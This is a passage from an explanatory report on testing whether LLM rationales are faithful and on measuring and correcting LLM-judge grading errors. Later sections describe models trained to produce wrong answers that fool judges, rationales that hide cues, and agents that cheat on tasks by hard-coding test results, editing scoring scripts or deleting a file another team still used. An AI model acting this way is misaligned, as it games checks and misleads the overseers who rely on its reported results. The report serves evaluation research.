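Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, separated copying from continued reasoning. They revealed a stronger model's reasoning in ten stages and had weaker models either answer at once or reason further first. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, when the weaker models had to answer at once, 94.5% of their first correct answers came only once the text had stated the answer. When they could reason further, 88.1% came before that point. The text contributed little to some of these successes, since the weaker models could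 solve 16% to 46% of the problems alone.

Reasoning that ends in a wrong answer can still be usable. When Roytburg and colleagues gave the weaker models the beginning of such reasoning, the models sometimes reached the right answer. This happened more often when the reasoning came from models whose correct solutions had been easy to continue. But accuracy was on average 33 percentage points lower than with correct reasoning. With the incorrect reasoning, Phi-3-Mini scored 18.5% in mathematics, below the 21.4% it scored with no help.

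Accuracy was also lower than the weak model's unaided accuracy in the other five pairings of weak model and subject. This doesn't prove that the wrong reasoning lowered accuracy, because the unaided scores may come from a different mix of problems, and the problems that strong models get wrong are probably harder. The comparison also gives no evidence that wrong reasoning is better than none.

Reasoning that is easy to continue can also be easier to check. In a test with planted errors, Phi-3-Mini flagged reasoning it judged to be wrong. In mathematics, a model's transfer utility had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the share of Phi-3-Mini's flags on that model's reasoning that were correct. For the science questions, no such relationship remained after the researchers accounted for length, probably because Phi-3-Mini lacked the facts it needed.

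### Predicting what the model will do next

A good explanation should also help a reader predict the model's answers to related questions. If a model rejects the C version of `prev` because C's remainder can be negative, it should also reject a C translation that returns `(i - 2) % n` when the original Python wraps round.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a two-step test. A predictor receives the original question, the model's answer and a changed question, and predicts the model's answer to the changed question. It then predicts again with the explanation. Any improvement is due to the explanation, so an explanation that only restates the original answer gets no credit.

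Current explanations can fail this test. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that explanations from Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B did not help five predictors, ranging from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. Training the Qwen models to explain their behaviour helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the specific predictions in the explanations were often wrong.

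### Inserting a cue

Faithfulness tests make a change and check how it affects the answer. One method adds a cue to the prompt, such as "A senior developer thinks this function is correct." If the cue changes the model's answer but the rationale doesn't mention it, the rationale has left out something that affected the answer. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models could follow biasing cues without mentioning them.

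Reasoning models still do this, but how often is hard to measure. *Lie to Me* reports a faithfulness rate of 69.7% for open reasoning models when Claude Sonnet judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the cue, and 82.6% on the same tests when a combination of keyword matching and another language model did. The two rates differed most, by 43 percentage points, for cues that stated a user's opinion. The models' ranking was stable, so the test is better for comparing models than for estimating how often their reasoning is faithful.

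Omitting a cue is good evidence against a rationale, but mentioning it is much weaker evidence in the rationale's favor, because a rationale can correctly state that the answer followed the senior developer's opinion and still misdescribe everything else. The test also covers only the influences that a researcher thinks to insert.

### Changing the rationale

Lanham and colleagues, also in 2023, edited the rationale itself, cutting it short or inserting a mistake, and checked whether the model's final answer changed. If the answer stays the same when most of the rationale is missing, the missing part probably wasn't needed.

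*Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* (Leelar, Chorasiya and colleagues, 2026) reports a related test on generated code. Six model configurations answered 304 questions about databases by writing SQL, a database language, or Python. The researchers compared coherent step-by-step reasoning in English with three replacements placed in the prompt, and ran the code to check whether it returned the right result.

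| Replacement | Accuracy compared with coherent reasoning |
|---|---|
| Unrelated filler of similar length | -0.36 points |
| Reasoning-like text with its words scrambled | +0.16 points |
| Reasoning for a different question | -0.49 points |

None of the differences was statistically significant. But coherent reasoning had raised accuracy by only about 1.3 points over writing the code directly, so the replacements had little benefit to remove. The result shows that visible reasoning mattered little on this task. It doesn't show that particular rationales were unfaithful, because the researchers didn't edit each model's own reasoning.

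Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, look inside the rationale. For each step, they identify the earlier steps that justify it, then measure how much the model's prediction of the step depends on those and how much on the rest:

```text
unfaithfulness = dependence beyond the justifying steps
                 / total dependence on earlier steps
```

The four-step rationale about `prev` ends with the conclusion that the function returns the last position, which follows from the remainder being 4 and position 4 being last. If the model's prediction of that conclusion also depended strongly on the exact wording of the first step, the measure would count that dependence as unfaithful.

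Liu and colleagues found that, on mathematics and on questions that require several facts, models tended to be less certain of their answers when those answers depended more on steps the models had not stated as support. This unfaithfulness had no consistent relationship with whether the answer was right, so a high test score is little evidence that a model's rationales are faithful.

### Influence is not description

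All these interventions measure what affects the output. A model may need its written reasoning to reach an answer even though the text leaves out much of what the model computed. If removing a rationale doesn't change the answer, the rationale may still be true, because the model may repeat the calculation without writing it down.

Liu and colleagues come closer to testing the description because they compare how much the model depends on each step with the support the text presents. But they measure only dependence between written steps, with the question held fixed, so they would miss a model that followed the senior developer's opinion from the start and then wrote a well-connected argument for it.

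*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) notes that there is "no gold metric" for faithfulness, because researchers don't know the model's underlying reasoning and so can't compare the text with it. Human judgment can't easily fill this gap, since people can judge whether an explanation sounds right but not whether it matches the model's computation. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) studies whether faithfulness metrics agree when researchers train models to score better on them. Even perfect agreement would not show that the metrics were valid, because they could all make the same errors.

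The tests are therefore better at exposing unfaithful rationales than at confirming faithful ones. If a cue reliably changes the verdict and the rationale doesn't mention it, the rationale has left out something that affected the verdict, whatever else the model computed.

### What replaces the label for code

A model reviewing code usually gives a verdict, such as "correct" or "incorrect", so label-consistency tests apply directly. But these tests are weak when there are only two possible verdicts, because many different bugs lead to the same verdict of "incorrect".

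Studies of security reviews show that a verdict can be a poor guide to the quality of the reasoning behind it. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) checked six stages of models' reasoning about vulnerabilities and found almost the same error rates whether the verdict was right or wrong. An LLM judge that read one rationale as a whole passed it, missing a contradiction that a separate check caught. *Beyond True or False* (2026) found flawed reasoning in 2,846 of 4,560 cases (62%), but only 14 cases where sound reasoning came with a wrong label.

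Predicting a program from its rationale is harder than predicting a verdict, because many programs can follow from the same rationale. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) describes the same difficulty for news summaries. An explanation may tell a reader that the summary will include the main event, but not the exact words. For code, a tester can ask for a narrower prediction that a computer can check.

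| Instead of the label | What the reader predicts from the rationale | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Test outcome | Whether the program passes a particular test | Does `prev(0, 5)` return 4? |
| Fault location | Which expression causes the failure | The `%` applied to a negative number |
| Changed output | How the program's behaviour changes if the rationale changes | `prev(0, 5)` returns 0 if the first item should stay in place |

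Test outcomes work well as the labels in label-consistency metrics. The simulator receives the task and the test, but not the program, and predicts whether the program will pass. It then predicts again with the rationale. To limit leakage, the tester should leave out tests whose results the rationale states and remove any copy of the program from the rationale.

A stricter test of a review is whether a second model can find the fault using the explanation, once the tester has removed line numbers and quoted code from it. REV's idea also applies if the baseline is "The translation is not correct", because an explanation then gets credit only for helping the reader find the fault. With planted bugs, the tester knows the right location in advance.

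A tester can check whether a rationale is faithful by editing it and seeing whether the program's outputs change. For example, the tester can edit the rationale for `prev` so that the first item stays in place instead of wrapping round, have the model write the program again from the edited rationale, and run both programs on the same inputs. The tester also needs to generate several programs from the unedited rationale to see how often the behaviour changes by chance.

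The cue test needs little adaptation. A tester could repeat Moon and colleagues' experiment with comments that declare code correct, and collect an explanation with each verdict. In the cases where the comment changed the verdict, the tester would count how often the explanation mentions the comment.

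## Measuring a grader's errors and the effect of optimising against it

A report that a model passed 63% of its tasks is based on a grader's verdicts, including the wrong ones. To estimate how often the grader is wrong, the tester can have people label a random sample of the outputs as correct or wrong and compare their labels with the grader's verdicts.

### Two error rates and Cohen's kappa

Comparing the grader's verdicts with the labels gives a false-acceptance rate and a false-rejection rate. Many papers instead report raw agreement, the share of outputs on which the grader and the label agree. Raw agreement can be high even for a useless grader. If 900 of 1,000 programs are correct, a grader that accepts everything agrees with the labels 90% of the time.

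Cohen's kappa allows for this by subtracting chance agreement, the agreement we would expect if the grader accepted the same share of programs but picked them at random:

```text
kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

The last two rows of this table use the rates at which GPT-4-turbo accepted Java functions in Crupi and colleagues' study.

| Grader | Correct programs in 1,000 | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
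|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 900 | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Accepts 72% of correct programs and 50% of wrong ones | 900 | 70% | 66% | 0.12 |
| Accepts 72% of correct programs and 50% of wrong ones | 500 | 61% | 50% | 0.22 |

Raw agreement ranks the useless grader first, while kappa ranks it last. But kappa also changes with the mix of correct and wrong outputs, so the same judge scores 0.12 on one set and 0.22 on the other. A tester should therefore also report both error rates and the numbers of correct and wrong outputs used to calculate them. If a sample contains only ten wrong programs and the grader accepts five, the 95% interval for its false-acceptance rate runs from about 24% to 76%.

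The error rates also depend on which mistakes the sample contains. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (Amin, Watanobe and colleagues, 2026) tested four LLM judges on programs from a contest track that allowed AI tools. The Claude and Gemini judges predicted the contest's verdicts about equally well, but Claude was better at detecting single bugs that the researchers had planted in accepted programs. Giving the judges the full problem statement instead of its identifier improved their predictions considerably, so error rates measured with one prompt may not hold for another.

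### Disagreement among the people who supply the labels

For summaries and other subjective tasks, the label is usually the median of several people's ratings, which can hide disagreement between them. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) used Krippendorff's alpha to measure this disagreement. They reanalysed ratings of Crupi and colleagues' code summaries, along with 400 descriptions of code changes and 124 Java snippets rated for readability.

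On readability, the model Mistral Large had an alpha of 0.28 with the median of nine people's ratings, while the nine people had an alpha of 0.23 with each other. Matching a median is easier than matching individual ratings, so these figures don't show that the judge did better than people. When He and colleagues compared each person with the median of the other eight, the human alpha rose to 0.40. On the adequacy of Java summaries, the same comparison gave 0.84 for people and 0.58 for GPT-4-turbo. Newer models also scored well below people, with 0.59 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.52 for GPT-5.5 and 0.49 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

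Judges can look better than human raters on disputed summaries because of how those summaries are selected. Choosing summaries that raters disagreed about lowers the raters' agreement with each other without affecting the judge's figure. For summaries to which all three raters gave different adequacy scores, GPT-4-turbo's alpha with the median was 0.41 to 0.45, while the raters' alpha with each other was about zero. To measure the effect of this selection, the researchers put one rater in the judge's place and used the other two raters' scores to decide which summaries were disputed. That rater appeared to beat the other two by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. GPT-4-turbo's lead on the same summaries was smaller, at 0.26 and 0.30.

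He and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's agreement alongside a held-out person's, separately for items with high and low consensus. Alpha is hard to interpret even on items with perfect consensus, because it falls when ratings are bunched together. Opus 4.8 had an alpha of -0.03 on change descriptions where all six people gave the same rating for how well the reason was explained.

### Correcting a pass rate

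When the labels are reliable, a tester can use the error rates to correct a pass rate. Call the share of correct outputs that the grader accepts its true-acceptance rate, which is 1 minus the false-rejection rate. The outputs that pass are the accepted correct ones plus the accepted wrong ones:

```text
pass rate = accuracy × true acceptance + (1 − accuracy) × false acceptance
```

Here are two models graded by the judge from the table above.

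| True accuracy | Passes from correct outputs | Passes from wrong outputs | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.40 × 0.72 = 0.288 | 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.300 | 0.588 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 × 0.72 = 0.432 | 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.200 | 0.632 |

The better model leads by 20 points in accuracy but only 4.4 in pass rate, because the judge multiplies every accuracy gap by the difference between its two acceptance rates, 0.72 − 0.50 = 0.22. The pass rate overstates a model's accuracy when that accuracy is below about 0.64 and understates it when it is above.

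Solving the equation for accuracy gives the correction:

```text
accuracy = (pass rate − false acceptance) / (true acceptance − false acceptance)
```

For the first model, the formula gives (0.588 − 0.50) / 0.22 = 0.40. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978, and people who evaluate medical screening tests have long used it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for LLM judges.

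### The uncertainty that the correction adds

Dividing by 0.22 multiplies any error in the pass rate by about 4.5. The two acceptance rates are also estimates from a limited number of labels. Lee and colleagues combine all three sources of uncertainty:

```text
variance = [ P(1 − P)/n + (1 − a)² × F(1 − F)/w + a² × T(1 − T)/c ] / (T − F)²

P = pass rate on n outputs        a = corrected accuracy
F = false acceptance, measured on w wrong outputs
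T = true acceptance, measured on c correct outputs
```

Suppose the judge passes 58.8% of 1,000 outputs, and people have labelled 200 others, 80 of them correct and 120 wrong. Correcting for the judge's errors gives an accuracy of 40%, with a 95% interval of about plus or minus 33 points. The 200 labels alone would give 40% plus or minus 7 points. With a judge this poor, the correction removes the bias but produces a less precise estimate than the human labels alone.

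Lee and colleagues' formula implies that a judge equally accurate on correct and wrong outputs must be right at least 85% of the time for the corrected score to beat hand labels alone, even with unlimited automatic grades. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' responses. None met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, an easier set for judges.

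Correcting a score for a judge's errors can give impossible results when the error rates are estimated from very few labels. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one of the judge's two error rates rested on three labels for a film catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used larger samples, and its classifier was right on 61 of 70 positive cases and 91 of 94 negative ones. The researchers still redrew both rates and the underlying data 10,000 times, corrected the score each time, and reported the range that held 95% of the results.

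### Combining hand labels with automatic grades

Prediction-powered inference uses the same two ingredients differently. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as combining a small labelled sample with predictions on a large unlabelled one. The tester measures how far the judge's pass rate is from the truth on the labelled outputs, then shifts its pass rate on the others by that amount:

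```text
estimate = pass rate on unlabelled outputs
         + (accuracy on labelled outputs − pass rate on labelled outputs)
```

If people mark 42% of the 200 labelled outputs correct and the judge passes 60% of the same outputs, the judge's pass rate is 18 points too high. Subtracting 18 points from its 58.8% pass rate on the other 1,000 outputs gives a corrected rate of 40.8%.

A refinement called PPI++ controls how much the judge counts. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes it in this form:

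```text
estimate = accuracy on labelled outputs
         + λ × (pass rate on unlabelled outputs − pass rate on labelled outputs)
```

Setting λ = 1 gives the previous formula, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the judge. The method uses the λ that makes the estimate most precise, about 0.18 for the judge in this example.

The next table gives approximate 95% margins for a model with a true accuracy of 40%, using 200 random hand labels and 1,000 further automatic grades.

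| Method | Judge accepts 72% of correct and 50% of wrong outputs | Judge accepts 96% of correct and 1% of wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Hand labels alone | ±6.8 points | ±6.8 points |
| Corrected pass rate | ±33 points | ±3.8 points |
| PPI++ | ±6.7 points | ±3.3 points |

The poor judge barely improves PPI++'s estimate but does not worsen it, while a good judge halves the margin. PPI++ is the safer default when the tester can label a random sample of the outputs under evaluation. Most versions of the method assume that earlier results did not influence which outputs people label, so a tester should not label only the suspicious ones.

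### Why a correction stops working when the outputs change

Labels are expensive, so a tester may want to reuse them for the next model, but prediction-powered inference doesn't allow this. In the example with two models, the judge overstates the first model's accuracy by 18.8 points. Subtracting 18.8 points from the second model's pass rate of 63.2% gives 44.4%, although its true accuracy is 60%.

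The Rogan–Gladen correction would give the right answer there, because it assumes only that the two acceptance rates stay the same. But those rates depend on which outputs the judge sees, and another model may make mistakes that are harder to spot. Suppose a third model also has an accuracy of 0.40, but the judge accepts 60% of its wrong outputs instead of 50%. Its pass rate is 0.40 × 0.72 + 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.648. With the old rates, the correction estimates its accuracy as (0.648 − 0.50) / 0.22 = 0.67, which puts it ahead of the model whose accuracy is 0.60.

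Fiedler found much larger changes than this. When Gemma 4 31B judged answers to biology questions, the gap between its true- and false-acceptance rates was 0.53 for answers by Qwen2.5 7B but only 0.18 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, a correction that used the same rates for both models ranked the less accurate one first with high confidence. Checking whether the rates are stable requires labelled answers from every model, which removes much of the saving.

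### Training on a judge's verdicts

Training a model to produce answers its judge accepts can make those answers more convincing without making them more correct. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answer grade-school mathematics problems from the benchmark GSM8K and judge its own answers. Zhou then trained the model to make answers like the accepted ones more likely and answers like the rejected ones less likely. Zhou kept an answer key but withheld it from both the model and the judge throughout.

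| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| True accuracy | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Wrong answers accepted by the model itself | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Wrong answers accepted by Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Wrong answers accepted by Gemma-3-12B | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Wrong answers accepted by all three | 0.44 | 0.55 |

The first two rows come from three training runs, and the others from the run with the smallest change. When Zhou instead rewarded the model for matching the key, using the same training method and data, accuracy rose by 0.03 and the judge's pass rate did not diverge from accuracy.

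A tester who measured the judge's acceptance rates before training, then used them to correct the accuracy afterwards, would still get the wrong result. The corrected accuracy would be (0.938 − 0.651) / (0.964 − 0.651), or about 0.92, when the true accuracy is 0.20.

The Llama and Gemma judges took no part in the training, yet they accepted more of the wrong answers afterwards. The model had therefore learned to make errors that look right to judges in general. When all three judges were used as the reward, the share of the model's wrong answers that the panel accepted still rose from 41% to 73%, on a smaller set of questions.

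Judges make some of the same mistakes on code even without such training. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write programs for 120 recent LiveCodeBench problems, then had that model, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B judge them. The three accepted 45%, 26% and 60% of the wrong programs, respectively. A panel that passed a program only when all three accepted it still let through 16% of the wrong ones, compared with about 7% if their mistakes had been independent.

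Zhou trained only small models, and the main experiment suppressed their reasoning by requiring a short answer in a fixed format. This kept accuracy near 20% on problems that Qwen3-4B solves 93% of the time when allowed to reason. The gap between pass rate and accuracy cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, so it has less room to grow when the model is more accurate. With reasoning allowed, the gap was only about 9 to 13 percentage points. The effect also varied between runs. When Gemma-3-12B was trained, the pass rate rose clearly in three of five runs. The experiment shows that training can make a judge's pass rate meaningless, but the size of the effect may be very different for a frontier model on hard tasks.

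### Picking the best of many samples

The same thing can happen without training. Many systems generate several programs for a task and keep one that the grader accepts. Suppose a model always solves 60 of 100 problems and never solves the other 40, and the grader accepts every correct program and 10% of wrong ones.

With one attempt at each problem, the grader accepts 60 correct programs and 4 wrong ones. With 16 attempts, the chance that it accepts at least one wrong program for an unsolved problem is 1 − 0.9^16, or about 81%.

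| Attempts per problem | Correct programs kept | Wrong programs kept | Share of kept programs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 4 | 6% |
| 16 | 60 | about 33 | 35% |

The pass rate rises from 64% to 93%, while the model solves the same number of problems as before. The grader's false-acceptance rate is still 10% per program, but selecting from 16 attempts gives it more chances to accept a wrong one. The calculation assumes that the grader judges each attempt independently. If a model makes the same mistake in all 16 programs, the grader is likely to accept or reject them together, and the increase is smaller.

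Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B judge its own programs for the LiveCodeBench problems. With one program per problem, the judge's pass rate was 0.20 above the share that passed the unit tests. When the judge picked from 16 programs, the difference grew to 0.59, while the share that passed the tests rose only from 0.27 to 0.29.

Weak tests have the same effect, as in the earlier pass@100 example. In either case, a tester should measure error rates on the outputs that result from selection or training, using labels or tests held out from that process.

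### Making the judge answer first

In Zhou's mathematics experiment, the judge still accepted 71.9% of the trained model's wrong answers when told to solve the problem itself and reject when uncertain. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the one shown, and counted an acceptance only if the two matched. This reduced the false acceptance rate to 1.2%.

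When a problem has one right answer, a judge that works independently can match a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Qwen3-4B solves 93% of these problems, so it should accept at most 7% of wrong answers. The recomputing judge accepted 71.9%, which means that the answer on the page had influenced its own. Hiding the given answer until the judge had finished worked just as well as making it commit to its own answer first.

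Some of the gain may come from the higher token limit and the use of reasoning. In the experiment with Gemma-3-12B, the ordinary judge could write only 256 tokens, while the judge that solved the problem first could write 2,048 and had reasoning enabled.

Committing first also worked as a training reward. Across three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The reward stopped the model from learning to deceive the judge, but it did not improve the model's accuracy in mathematics.

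Code is harder to grade because a judge that has written its own program can't just check whether another program matches it. Zhou's test used 16 programs per problem. The difference between the pass rate Qwen3-8B gave and the pass rate on the tests fell from 0.38 to 0.23 when the model committed to its own solution before judging the others. For Qwen3-1.7B, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the difference rose from 0.59 to 0.64.

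A tester can get closer to the mathematics case by asking the judge for something narrower than a program. The judge could state what `prev(0, 5)` should return before seeing any translation of `prev`. If it answers 4, running the faulty C version exposes the bug. That answer is a model-written test, with the same limits as any other. For a summary, the judge could list in advance the facts a reader needs. Deciding whether the summary conveys each fact still takes judgement, so the judge's own error rate no longer sets a firm upper limit on the rate of false acceptances.

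### Cheating on agent tasks

An agent that can edit files and run commands can get past a grader not only by writing a convincing answer but also by reading the tests, hard-coding their results or changing the scoring script. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% of them cheated in the first round. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations.

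Models differ widely in how often they cheat. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a collection of 17 benchmarks, in December 2026. One of them, Reward Hacking, gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in fewer than 1% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, an older Google model.

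According to Faisal, Gray Swan counts three kinds of behaviour in these percentages: tampering with a scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using. That failure did not depend on a grader accepting wrong work, so the percentages are not false-acceptance rates. A low rate is reassuring about a model's behaviour in those 25 scenarios, but a tester still has to check the passes on any other benchmark.

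Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that researchers usually rely on human inspection or LLM judges to spot cheating, and that both can be unreliable. Efroni instead plants loopholes in the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This gives a dependable count for the planted loopholes, but it doesn't cover any others an agent may find.
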